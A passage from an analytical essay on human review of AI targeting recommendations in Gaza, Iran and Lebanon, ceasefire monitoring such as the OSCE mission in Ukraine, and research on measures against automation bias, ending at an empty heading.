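A person who approves a strike on the wrong target may have trusted the software too much, followed orders that accepted a known error rate, had too little time, or worked from an outdated or false file. People often call all of these automation bias, although only trusting the software too much fits the definition. The table lists what would count as evidence for each explanation and how much of that evidence is public.

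| Explanation | Records that would support it | Public evidence from Gaza | Public evidence from Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual automation bias | Approvals of wrong recommendations by people who had time, authority to refuse and contrary evidence in front of them | A few officers' remarks about trusting the system | Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag bad intelligence |
| Orders that accept a known error rate | The orders themselves, and a change in approvals across all reviewers when the orders change | Several accounts of cut-offs, looser confirmation and casualty limits | None found |
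| Too little time | Review times and caseloads, with more mistakes caught in longer reviews | One officer's estimate of 20 seconds | Strike totals and accounts of rushed vetting |
| Stale or false data | The file as the reviewer saw it, with the date of each source | Accounts of reused phones and empty houses | Several consistent accounts of the Minab file |

An army that kept good records could distinguish between the possible causes of bad approvals. In a hypothetical example, investigators find that 100 of the recommendations sent to reviewers were wrong. The reviewers had refused 10 of the 50 they spent less than a minute on, and 40 of the 50 they spent more than ten minutes on. Lack of time then looks like the main cause of the bad approvals, unless the longer reviews went to easier cases.

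Suppose instead that they refused 10 out of 50 in both groups. The extra minutes would then have made no difference, and investigators would next check the files. If a file contained only a ten-year-old label, a careful reviewer would probably have approved it too, so the fault lies with the data. If it contained last month's photograph of a playground, the reviewer approved it despite the evidence.

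At that point, logged reasons and the dates of orders become useful. A reviewer who writes "score above cut-off, one confirmation, within casualty limit" is applying a rule. If refusals fall across the whole unit on the morning after a new order, the order is a better explanation than a sudden change in forty people's psychology. Automation bias is the likeliest explanation for what remains, particularly if the reviewer noted the playground and wrote that the system must know better. (Few people would write that, and many would paste in the same sentence every time, so logged reasons are weaker evidence than review times.)

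The explanations can also combine. In Minab the data were stale, and haste made it less likely that anyone would notice. In Gaza the army's orders seem to have set, or at least permitted, the 20-second review time, which makes time pressure partly a result of orders. A total rejection rate would not be enough to separate the explanations. Investigators would have to know which recommendations were wrong, which can be hard to establish after an air strike, even for an army that wants to.

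### The records that governments have not released

Neither Israel nor the United States has published rejection rates, review times or logged reasons for its targeting systems. It is often unclear whether AI was used in a strike at all. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told a reporter that machine learning had helped identify targets for a night of strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars calls this the first public US statement of its kind about individual strikes. When later asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. That answer would conflict with Moore's statement if the question concerned the same night.

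Without such records, researchers can only compare totals. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars data on Somalia, where the United States introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before the introduction, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

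But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and the rules for strikes there changed. As in Gaza, the extra deaths could be due to the new software, looser rules or both. Shabibi found no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His figures do not show that it increased harm either, and he accepts that other factors contributed.

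More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth asking about civilian casualties in Iran, including the Minab strike, and the role of AI in choosing targets. Oliverio reported that witnesses at the Washington hearing on 16 September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. That warning applies even without automation bias, because approval adds just as little control when the reviewer has a file containing false information or an order to accept the output.

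On 2 November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out questions that members of Congress should ask Defense Department officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm (*Questions for Congress*). Officials could answer such questions by describing policy, as Hegseth did when he said that humans make the decisions, but only records of particular decisions would help anyone choose between the four explanations.

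Officials told Bloomberg that the Minab review had been nearly complete for months. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), so officials seem to have reached some view of what went wrong. If the Pentagon still has the target file as the approving officer saw it, outsiders would learn a good deal if it were released with the date of each source and the times the officer opened and approved the file.

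## Targeting and monitoring while a ceasefire is in force

Two recent ceasefires, in Lebanon from November 2024 and in Gaza from October 2025, come closest to the situation of the officer at the line. In both, Israel kept its drones and intelligence systems running after most of the fighting had stopped. Most public information about their use comes from journalists. In Ukraine, by contrast, unarmed international monitors spent years recording ceasefire breaches with cameras, drones and other sensors, but had no power to respond with force.

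### The killing of Ahmad Turmus

Israeli strikes continued in southern Lebanon throughout the 15 months of the first ceasefire. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Bulos, 2026) reconstructs the strike that killed Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old member of Hezbollah, from interviews with his family. Turmus lived in Talloosah, a village less than three miles from the Israeli border. He was visiting relatives one Monday in February 2026 when an Israeli officer telephoned and asked whether he wanted to die with the people around him or alone. Turmus said "Alone" and hung up. He told his family that the Israelis were after him, refused their pleas to escape in disguise, and drove away. Two missiles hit his car less than 30 seconds later.

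His family said he was a former fighter who had moved to an administrative role as he grew older. He was Hezbollah's liaison with the villagers, and during the ceasefire he coordinated repair workers and civil defence crews to get the village running again. Israel acknowledged the strike and said he was working on "military and financial matters" to restore Hezbollah's infrastructure.

Nobody disputes that Israel hit its intended target, but accounts differ on what he did for Hezbollah. In the ICRC's view, members of an armed group who have no fighting role keep their protection as civilians, though some governments interpret the law as allowing more members to be targeted. On the family's account, then, he was probably not a lawful target. Israel's account could make him one, but "military and financial matters" might mean moving rockets or paying pensions.

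Under the ceasefire, Israel had undertaken to carry out no offensive operations in Lebanon but kept its right of self-defence. A man visiting relatives is not about to attack anyone, so the strike could count as defensive only on the broader reading, which lets Israel act against Hezbollah's efforts to rebuild.

Bulos describes an AI-powered system that draws on phones and Wi-Fi signals, footage from drones and street cameras, official records, and online posts. An AI specialist who used to work with defence firms told him that drones had probably filmed Turmus's face, home and number plate. The specialist said they could also have imitated a mobile-phone mast to make his phone connect, and that Israel could have kept following him even if he changed SIM cards. Software then links the data to a single identity, builds a timeline of the person's activity and maps his contacts. It compares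 the result with the behaviour of known threats, looks for departures from routine, and produces a threat profile.

Bulos writes that an algorithm picked Turmus, but gives no source for that and says it is unclear what moved him from surveillance to the kill list. Several facts might have drawn attention to him, though it is a guess that any of them influenced the software. One of his sons had died as a Hezbollah fighter in 2024, and the exploding pagers that Israel used against the group that September had injured another. The day before his death he switched off his phone, and he left it at home when he went to a municipal meeting. The officer called soon after he got back and switched it on.

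Data of this kind are far more reliable for locating a man than for determining what work he does. Someone restoring electricity to a damaged village will phone builders, officials and whoever is paying, and someone rebuilding an armed group's positions might make very similar calls. To tell the two apart, an analyst would probably need to know what people said in the calls or what the builders built. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist who has studied targeting based on such data, told Bulos that software can mistake relatives, propagandists and finance workers for combatants because they communicate in similar patterns.

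Turmus had not bothered to change phones, because he assumed that the Israelis already knew him. Hezbollah's fighters, by contrast, have since adopted more secure communications and smaller units, according to a retired Lebanese general whom Bulos interviewed. If fighters hide better than administrators, a system that relies on phones will tend to find administrators. (This is an inference, and testing it would take figures that Israel has not released.)

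An officer made the phone call, so at least one person took part in the decision before the missiles were fired. His question suggests that the military wanted to spare the other people in the house, but we cannot tell from it whether anyone had checked the evidence about Turmus's role. Bulos's account does not include the system's output, a reviewer's name or rank, or how long a review took. Any reviewer probably had far more than a minute, because the family remembered a drone overhead all day and Israel chose when to strike. We therefore cannot count the case as an example of either automation bias or careful review.

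Even with the records, the system's accuracy would be hard to measure. Bulos also describes Raven Sentry, an American program that predicted where insurgents in Afghanistan would attack. By 2021 its success rate was about 70 per cent, roughly the same as human analysts', according to a US Army colonel who wrote about it. The army could score each prediction by waiting to see whether an attack took place. But if a system classifies a man as rebuilding Hezbollah's forces and a missile then kills him, later events will not show whether the classification was right, so somebody has to investigate what he was doing.

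### The yellow line in Gaza

The Gaza ceasefire left Israeli troops in control of roughly half the territory, behind a boundary known as the yellow line. On 17 October 2025, a week after the ceasefire began, Israeli troops fired on a vehicle in Gaza City. Gaza's civil defence agency said the shooting killed 11 members of one family. The Israeli military said the vehicle had crossed the yellow line, kept approaching after warning shots, and posed an imminent threat. Much of the line was unmarked on the ground at the time, so the family may not have known where it was.

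A sensor can detect that a vehicle has crossed a line much more easily than it can determine what the driver intends. This makes a line attractive as a rule, but it creates a risk of treating the crossing itself as evidence of an attack, even though a lost driver can cross at the same point as an attacker.

By August 2026 Israel's orders strictly limited fire beyond the Yellow Line. Ganot (2026), in *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line*, interviewed a commander of reservists in central Gaza. On 7 August a drone had filmed two men digging in the ruins beyond the line, passing a bucket between them and apparently trying to hide what they were doing. The commander called them Hamas operatives. He said they were unarmed and he did not know what they were handling, but that it was "clearly not innocent". His troops could film the men but not fire at them. He said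 the procedures had recently tightened amid diplomatic talks on Gaza, and that "today we are not allowed to fire beyond the Yellow Line".

The order restrained his troops regardless of what their sensors showed. Permission depended on where the two men were, so it would not have changed even if a program had labelled them as attackers with 99 per cent confidence. An order like this limits the harm that automation bias can do, even among officers who believe everything on the screen.

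Ganot's report does not mention AI, and the commander seems to have become certain from his own interpretation of the video. People digging in ruins may be burying a bomb, but they may also be looking for belongings or a body. If software trained on wartime footage had also flagged the men, the commander might have taken the flag as independent confirmation, even though both judgements would have been based on the same video.

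The order also puts soldiers at risk. The commander expected a small group to cross the line, attack with a bomb or gunfire and run back, and his troops could do little except wait. If he was right about the men with the bucket, a soldier may die because of the order. A government that gives such an order accepts that risk to reduce the risk of restarting the war. Better sensors could make both risks easier to estimate, but the government would still have to decide which one to accept.

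In February 2026, Israel killed a man in a Lebanese village who was not attacking anyone. In August, it forbade troops in Gaza to fire at men whom the troops' commander believed to be preparing an attack. A difference in sensors probably does not explain this contrast, because a drone was watching in both cases. Different orders, and the politics behind them, are a more likely explanation. However, two incidents are limited evidence, and one commander cannot speak for every unit in Gaza.

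### The drone-fleet documents

*בינה מלאכותית במל"טים* (Kikar HaShabbat, 2026) summarizes a Haaretz report on internal Israeli military documents, obtained by Haaretz, that describe the AI in the military's drones. According to the summary, the drone fleet became a central "target generator" in Gaza and Lebanon and flew at five times its routine intensity. Some drones carry a computer called SITS ("Server in the Sky"), which analyses sensor data, identifies and classifies targets, and selects the recipients of the information, from the command centre to troops on the ground. If clouds or an anti-aircraft threat cause one drone to lose sight of a target, SITS passes the tracking to another.

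A second system, WAPS, lets one drone film about 80 square kilometres at once with ten cameras, an area more than a fifth the size of the Gaza Strip. Operators can play the recording backwards to find where a shot or a group of people came from.

The documents concern the war as a whole, and the summary describes no decision made under ceasefire rules, but both systems would matter under a ceasefire. SITS selects who receives which information, so it could leave a commander with a filtered set of options, a problem Talbert calls the triage trap. WAPS could help a commander resist a misleading alert. For example, an officer who could rewind the video of two people with a long object might see them leave a farm with a pipe.

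The military told Haaretz that it uses AI only as an aid, not as a replacement for human involvement and judgement, and that every strike requires an individual human assessment under international law. The statement does not explain how reviewers carry out this assessment. It also covers only compliance with international law, and during a ceasefire a strike on a lawful target may still break the agreement.

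### From an explosion to a responsible party

Each side in a ceasefire has reasons to blame the other, so the parties often ask a third party to record violations. In guidance for mediators, the United Nations (2022) distinguishes monitoring, verification and investigation, but warns that these terms have no set definitions and that the parties must agree on what they mean. Monitors observe compliance, directly or with instruments, and gather reports. Verification establishes whether an incident happened and whether it violated the agreement. If it did, and the agreement calls for an inquiry, investigators examine the circumstances and try to establish who was responsible. An oversight body then usually reviews their findings and assigns blame.

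In the invented example of the mortar bomb from the orchard, the explosion would send waves through the ground at up to about 8 kilometres a second and through the air at about 0.34 kilometres a second. A sensitive enough station 17 kilometres away would register the ground wave after two or three seconds and the sound after 50. Analysts can work out when and where the bomb exploded by comparing arrival times at several stations.

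To verify a report of mortar fire, monitors examine the crater on site. Its shape may indicate the direction the round came from, and fragments may identify the weapon. The monitors also have to check whether the ceasefire forbids all mortar fire or only mortar fire across the line.

To establish who fired, investigators need witnesses, intercepted messages or the other army's cooperation, as well as a radar track back to the firing point. The United Nations says that verification and investigation depend on unhindered access and guarantees of the team's safety, which the side that fired may well refuse to provide.

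Telling an accident from a deliberate attack is harder still. Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* that sensors can help clarify whether a violation was unintentional or the work of rogue actors. Without that information, the side under fire may assume the worst and shoot back. In the orchard case, drone footage might show a crew fire once, look alarmed and pack up, or it might show them correct their aim and fire again, with each bomb landing closer to the post.

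The footage would be good evidence about the second crew but weaker evidence about the first. An army that wants to send a warning may also fire one bomb into an empty field. Sensors record what people do, and monitors have to infer intention from those actions, from what happened before and after, and from what the other side says by telephone. Charap and colleagues recommend a joint commission of officers from both sides to handle such disputes.

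### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and Ukraine, ran a Special Monitoring Mission in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, calls it the world's largest dedicated third-party ceasefire monitoring operation. The mission began before the war in the eastern Donbas region and later took on monitoring the ceasefires in the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015.

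In September 2021 the mission had 692 unarmed civilian monitors, according to the OSCE's *Status Report* (2021). The line of contact they monitored was about 420 kilometres long. Charap and colleagues credit the mission with pioneering remote sensing in ceasefire monitoring. Over the years it used more than 50 short- and medium-range drones, several long-range ones, 24 fixed cameras, acoustic sensors and satellite images.

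*Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) reports that the OSCE mission recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021. That is an average of nearly 700 a day. But the Minsk agreements did not define a ceasefire violation or say exactly where the line of contact ran. Monitors did not determine which side was at fault, because the mission's mandate did not cover attribution. The OSCE wrote in its status report, "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts."

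A typical daily report from the OSCE (2021), covering the 24 hours to the evening of 20 December 2021, lists 354 ceasefire violations in the Donetsk region, including 215 explosions, up from 43 violations the day before. In the Luhansk region, the total rose from 1 to 229. The summary shows that the violence increased suddenly and sharply, but not who started it.

Verjee and Sticher explain in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* that the mission did not attribute violations because it needed the approval of all the states concerned, including Russia, to continue. They call this failure a fundamental weakness because it made it harder for other countries to penalize the violators. Western governments mostly condemned the Russian-backed separatists, while Russia and its allies emphasized Ukrainian violations.

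Some specialists think monitors do better to build confidence between the parties than to police them. Friedrich and Mackiewicz acknowledge that responsibility for violations can be very difficult to establish with certainty. A mission that blames one side may also lose access to that side's territory. They still think that attributing violations in Ukraine could have forced some accountability on Russia. Attribution alone would probably not have achieved much, since the Minsk agreements provided no penalty for violations. A former member of the mission told them that the number of violations "didn't matter" without political follow-up.

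### Why a count of explosions does not identify the violator

The mission's totals counted each event as one violation, whether it was an illumination flare or an exploding artillery shell. OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) breaks down the 48,749 violations recorded over about a year, after stronger ceasefire measures took effect on 27 July 2020. They were 25,005 bursts of fire, 13,975 explosions, 9,316 projectiles in flight, 265 muzzle flashes and 188 illumination flares.

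OSCE monitors often could not tell whether an explosion came from a weapon firing or a shell landing. Over one weekend in November 2021, they recorded 49 explosions in the Donetsk region, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records 660 ceasefire violations over weekend* (2021). They classified three as impacts, one as outgoing fire and one as an airburst, and left the other 44 undetermined. The same report included violations that the mission attributed to a live-fire training exercise, which was not an attack but did break a 2016 decision banning such training near the contact line.

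Suppose that a sensor registers one explosion on Army A's side of a ceasefire line. The table sets out several possible explanations.

| What happened | Evidence that would help to establish it | Who broke the ceasefire? |
|---|---|---|
| Army B fired a shell that landed there | Crater, fragments, radar track | Army B, unless the terms allowed it to return fire |
| Army A fired a gun towards Army B | Muzzle flash, outgoing projectile | Army A, with the same exception |
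| A farmer drove over an old mine | Mine fragments, no projectile | Perhaps nobody |
| Army A held a live-fire exercise | Location, advance notice, repeated fire at a range | Army A, if the terms ban exercises there |
| Army A shelled its own side to blame Army B | Radar track, witnesses, intercepted orders | Army A |

The case in the third row occurs in practice. By 19 September 2021, the OSCE had confirmed 68 civilian casualties in Ukraine that year. Mines, unexploded shells and similar objects had caused 37 of them, shelling 22 and small-arms fire 9.

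Even an accurate count of explosions on each side could mislead. In a hypothetical exchange, Army A fires five shells and Army B answers with fifty. The monitors record 55 explosions, 50 of them on Army A's territory, and Army A can present itself as the victim with an accurate map. Anyone trying to judge the exchange fairly would need to know who fired first, whether Army B was entitled to return fire, and whether fifty shells exceeded what the agreement or the law allowed.

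Violation counts also depend on where monitors can look. In the two weeks before 20 September 2021, the OSCE reported 22 restrictions on the mission's movement, 21 of them in areas outside government control. The mission's drones experienced signal interference 122 times, probably from jamming. Friedrich and Mackiewicz say that such limits led the mission to concentrate too much on areas under Ukrainian control. A simple tally of the violations seen in each area could therefore have made the side that kept monitors out look more compliant than it was.

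The totals were still useful for tracking the violence over time. The Kyiv Post reports that recorded violations fell from 299,633 in 2019 to 134,767 in 2020, and that the daily average dropped from 623 to 33 after the measures of July 2020 took effect. A change that large is hard to explain by where the monitors were looking, so the two sides had clearly reduced their fire, at least for a time.

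In Lebanon, it has often been easier to establish who carried out a strike than whether the target was legitimate. Israel acknowledged killing Turmus, but the two sides disagree about whether he was a legitimate target. The dispute continued under the truce of April 2026. On 29 April Lebanon's army said an Israeli strike had killed two people, including one of its soldiers, according to Bulos's newspaper. More sensors might show whether a building contains rockets, but they would not resolve whether the truce allows Israel to bomb it.

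### Proposals for sensors and AI

Charap and colleagues estimate that a future ceasefire line between Russia and Ukraine would run more than 3,300 kilometres, including borders and coast, and that covering it at the ratio of past missions would take about 330,000 peacekeepers. Since no one could provide that many, they propose combining drones, balloons, cameras, radar, buoys and satellites. A "fusion center" would bring the data together, and AI would reduce the number of people needed to interpret them.

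In *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, Dando, Egeland and Schutte (2025) propose adding instruments that detect vibrations in the ground and air. These could register artillery and missile strikes from hundreds of kilometres away, and could sit in bunkers where they would be hard to shoot at. The OSCE mission had tried short-range acoustic sensors, which had to be near the fighting, but had limited success and gave them up in 2020. The proposed seismic network would miss small-arms fire, which made up a large part of the OSCE's count. Dando and colleagues accept that seismology "cannot establish culpability on its own", but it can show whether an explosion took place, which would help when one side invents an attack.

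In *Enabling Peace*, Kemp (2026) supports using many of these tools but insists that they complement human monitors, not replace them. People would still have to talk to residents and soldiers, reassure communities that drones have terrorized, and analyse the data. Kemp also wants the parties to agree on what counts as a violation, because reporting every burst of small-arms fire would be untenable. He calls attribution a "tricky issue" and notes that when reports list violations without attributing them, the parties can pick out the entries that suit them.

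None of these proposals would have software decide who broke a ceasefire, but software in a fusion centre could largely end up making that decision in practice. Suppose the software labels an explosion "incoming artillery, probable origin: eastern side", and an analyst with hundreds of other alerts accepts the label. The public report would carry a human's approval, and a government might act on it. This is the same problem as the officer's four-second approval, except that the immediate result is an accusation rather than a strike.

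A mission that records 700 events a day could give each one a proper ten-minute review with about 15 analysts working eight-hour shifts. But a larger network of more sensitive sensors would produce far more alerts, and skilled reviewers may be scarce. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that the OSCE mission had trouble finding people who could analyse drone images. Verjee and Sticher advise monitors to use technology to focus on important violations rather than follow every shot.

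Analysts can also make errors of omission. An analyst who is used to a dense sensor network may assume that an area without alerts is quiet, when in fact someone has jammed the drone. Kemp warns against ranking information from technology above information from civilian monitors, because the parties may then shirk responsibility for violations that no sensor recorded. If a villager reports gunfire that does not appear on the screen, the seismic instruments may have missed it because they cannot detect rifles.

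### The missing measurements

The accounts of Turmus's death, the orders in Gaza and the OSCE's counts do not measure automation bias. They do not report how often software was wrong about a suspected violation, or how often a reviewer noticed. They therefore do not show whether people rely on such systems more heavily or less heavily during a ceasefire than in open war.

Monitoring missions may be the easiest setting in which to measure how often analysts catch software errors, because the missions can check some of their conclusions on the ground. In a hypothetical trial, a fusion centre's software labels the source of 500 explosions, and analysts accept or reject each label. Field teams then examine 100 of the craters, chosen at random, without knowing what the software or the analysts concluded. Twenty of the labels turn out to be wrong, and the analysts had accepted 16 of those, so they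 caught only a fifth of the software's mistakes in the sample. To find explosions that the system missed, the teams would also have to visit places where the sensors had reported nothing.

An army could run a similar check on its own alerts, but only where it could reach the site afterwards or had another reliable source. That would be difficult for alerts from beyond a line its troops may not cross. A monitoring mission's results may also not apply to the officer, because the mission's analysts can wait for the field team before they publish, while the officer may have to decide before someone disappears into a row of houses.

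## Measures meant to make human review effective, and their evidence

If such a trial showed that reviewers caught only a fifth of the software's mistakes, an army could change their training, their screens, the number of people who must agree, or the records it keeps. Researchers have tested versions of all these measures, mostly on students, clinicians and online volunteers. None of the tests found so far put people under ceasefire rules, so any estimate of how well a measure would work for an officer at the ceasefire line is an inference.

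### Training with known failures

One kind of training lets people see a decision aid fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the life-support system's readings before accepting the aid's advice, though still fewer than they should have.

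A simpler measure is to tell people about automation bias. In the experiment that compared lone student pilots with two-person crews, Skitka's group explained the bias to some of the students. Those students followed fewer wrong instructions, but their omission errors did not fall. This makes sense because a warning gives people a reason to doubt a message, and there is no message when software misses a launcher.

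General courses on AI may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored about 73 per cent, against 85 for colleagues who saw only correct advice. (Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.)

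The officer should probably train on her own software. She could practise on clips of pipes that it has labelled as launchers, mixed with correct alerts in the ratio she will meet under the ceasefire, which is 49 false alarms for every 19 correct alerts. This would take some hours before she goes on duty, but none of the minute she has for review. The Patriot crews had no such practice in spotting false alarms. But an instructor could overdo it, since many of the Australian trainees stopped trusting any of the labels after they caught one mistake.

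### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing a system's advice have something to compare the advice with. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who entered provisional findings before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

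The measure made people rely less on the software but no better at telling when it was right. Under a ceasefire, that might do more good than harm when the software recommends a strike, because most such recommendations are wrong. It would do more harm than good when the software correctly identifies a pipe and the officer has already typed "launcher".

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs with 199 people who were choosing how to cut the carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army should expect its officers to dislike such designs too.

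The officer can't work entirely without the software, since its alert prompts her to look at the two people. But the alert could show only "movement" for the first 15 seconds, before adding the label and the recommendation. That delay would use a quarter of her minute, and it wouldn't help with movements that the software never flagged.

### Sources, explanations and confidence figures

Explanations can increase misplaced trust, although officials and campaigners both ask for explainable systems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. People relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when these came with explanations. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

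In another experiment, explanations had no clear effect. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians predictions from an AI model, some of them systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, in the form of images showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

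Sources are useful because a reviewer can check them, whereas an explanation is often just another output of the program she is supposed to be checking. At Minab, a list of dated sources might have shown a reviewer that the label on the school was about ten years old. A fluent paragraph arguing that the building belonged to the navy would probably have made the error harder to notice. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made soldiers readier to approve the system's recommendations, but the published results do not show that they approved the right ones. An officer has time to open one dated photograph, which takes seconds, but not to read a whole file.

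Confidence figures have a mixed record too. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that such figures helped people match their trust to the case in front of them, but did not improve the final decisions. The figure also has to be right, and after a ceasefire a figure left over from the war may be badly wrong. If *b*₁ is the old base rate of threats and *b*₂ the new one, the correction is:

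Corrected odds = displayed odds × [*b*₂ ÷ (1 − *b*₂)] ÷ [*b*₁ ÷ (1 − *b*₁)]

Suppose the officer's 87 per cent was a true probability during the fighting, when 300 of every 1,000 movements were threats. The odds of a threat were then 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. Under the ceasefire only 20 movements in 1,000 are threats, which divides the odds by 21, to about 0.32 to 1. For the same video and software, the screen should now show 24 per cent instead of 87.

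The correction takes no review time, but it assumes that attackers and farmers each look much as they did before. Somebody has to estimate the new base rate, and an estimate from three quiet months would be too low on the morning of a surprise attack. There seems to be no published test of whether soldiers decide better when they see the lower number.

### Prompts to look for contrary evidence

General warnings tend to make people warier of all advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a language model's advice. They tested three ways of presenting the advice, including a disclaimer and highlighted uncertain passages. These reduced over-reliance, but people generally got no better at judging when to rely on the model. In some conditions they became more confident after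 misjudging this.

A prompt that raises a specific objection may do better. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues had a language model argue with groups who were using a second AI's recommendations. When the model argued against the recommendation, it showed some promise in helping the groups rely on the advice more appropriately, without adding much to their workload.

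The officer's screen could display the question "What would you expect to see if this were a work party?" If she controls the camera, she might then zoom out and notice the people laying pipes along the ditch, which would take perhaps ten seconds. By the fiftieth alert, she might well be typing the same answer every time, and a short experiment would not reveal this.

### Second reviewers and compulsory pauses

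Adding a second person did not help Skitka's students, though in principle it could help a great deal. With the system that produces 49 false alarms under the ceasefire, a reviewer who accepts half of them approves about 25. If two reviewers must both agree, they approve about 12 when their mistakes are unrelated, but still about 25 when they always make the same mistakes.

Two reviewers who look at the same grainy video with the same red box are likely to make many of the same mistakes. An army could make the second review more independent by hiding the label and the first officer's answer from the second reviewer, or by giving the second reviewer another source, such as the patrol's radio. The delay is small if both reviewers work at the same time, but if one waits for the other, the two people in the video may have reached the houses by then.

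A minimum review time is easier to enforce, but an officer can let it pass without reviewing anything. People in Buçinca's experiment who had to wait for the answer could use the time to form their own view. A pause after the answer has appeared may do less. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, extra time before the answer appeared made people rely more on their own judgement.

Ceasefires make slow review more practical. At ten minutes each, the 320 wartime alerts in the earlier example would take 53 hours to review, while the 68 alerts under the ceasefire would take about 11. The rule would still need an exception for imminent attacks. The officer's alert is a warning of such an attack, so the exception would cover the cases in which she most needs to slow down.

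### Logs, audits and planted errors

Accountability is one of the few measures that reduced both omission and commission errors in the flight simulator. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer of both when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An army that logs decisions but questions its officers only about delays would make them answer for speed when they should answer for accuracy or overall performance.

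Logging each decision takes a few seconds, plus the auditors' time. Auditors need to read approvals as well as refusals and know which recommendations were wrong. One way to ensure they know is to plant some wrong recommendations deliberately. Airport security routinely runs this kind of test with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and records whether the screener notices them.

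Planted cases might also reduce the omission errors that other measures do not address, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. An officer watching a quiet line is much closer to the second condition.

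However, planting a false threat in a system that can fire is too dangerous. A false missile track led to the death of the F/A-18 pilot in 2003. The test would be safer on a copy of the system with no link to any weapon, but officers would then know they were being tested.

### Safeguards for a ceasefire

Four further measures address the change in rules that a ceasefire brings. Armies and mediators already use parts of them, but their use with targeting software is mostly a proposal.

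On the day a ceasefire starts, an army could remove every wartime target from its active list. Analysts would restore a target only after dating the evidence and identifying the ceasefire term that allows force against it. This would stop a reviewer from approving a recommended strike that was lawful before the ceasefire but would now breach it. Reviewing 500 files at two hours each would take 1,000 hours, but few would be urgent because the ceasefire would forbid striking most of the targets. The army could archive the rest in case the war resumes. The nearest documented practice is in the US rules of engagement, which allow the authorities to stop treating an enemy force as hostile. No army appears to have described clearing its software's target lists in the same way.

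Someone also has to load new boundaries and rules into the software, and this kind of step does get missed. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded one set of identification codes. A ceasefire line is easy to add if it works as a separate block on strikes beyond certain coordinates, because engineers can test that in an afternoon. Retraining the part that recognizes people is much harder. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, warn that small changes to training data can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and that testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. Israel's order against firing beyond the yellow line is documented, but there is no public information on whether anyone entered it into targeting software.

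Armies already require higher-level approval when they expect a strike to kill many civilians. A brigade commander may know about a prisoner exchange due that evening when the officer does not. But the commander usually sees less of the video and may depend even more on the label. Each step up the chain takes minutes, so the orders would have to leave the officer free to act against someone who is already taking aim.

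The last measure is to telephone the other side, or a third party, before responding. The 2024 arrangement for Lebanon gave both states a channel for reporting alleged violations. Requiring forces to use such a channel before shooting back is a proposal, close to the joint commission that Charap and colleagues recommend. It suits the mortar bomb in the empty field much better than the two people near the houses, because a decision about the orchard can wait an hour. The other side may lie or fail to answer. The Patriot crew took the lack of a reply as confirmation of an attack, so the orders should settle in advance how to interpret silence.

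### Official rules on human judgement

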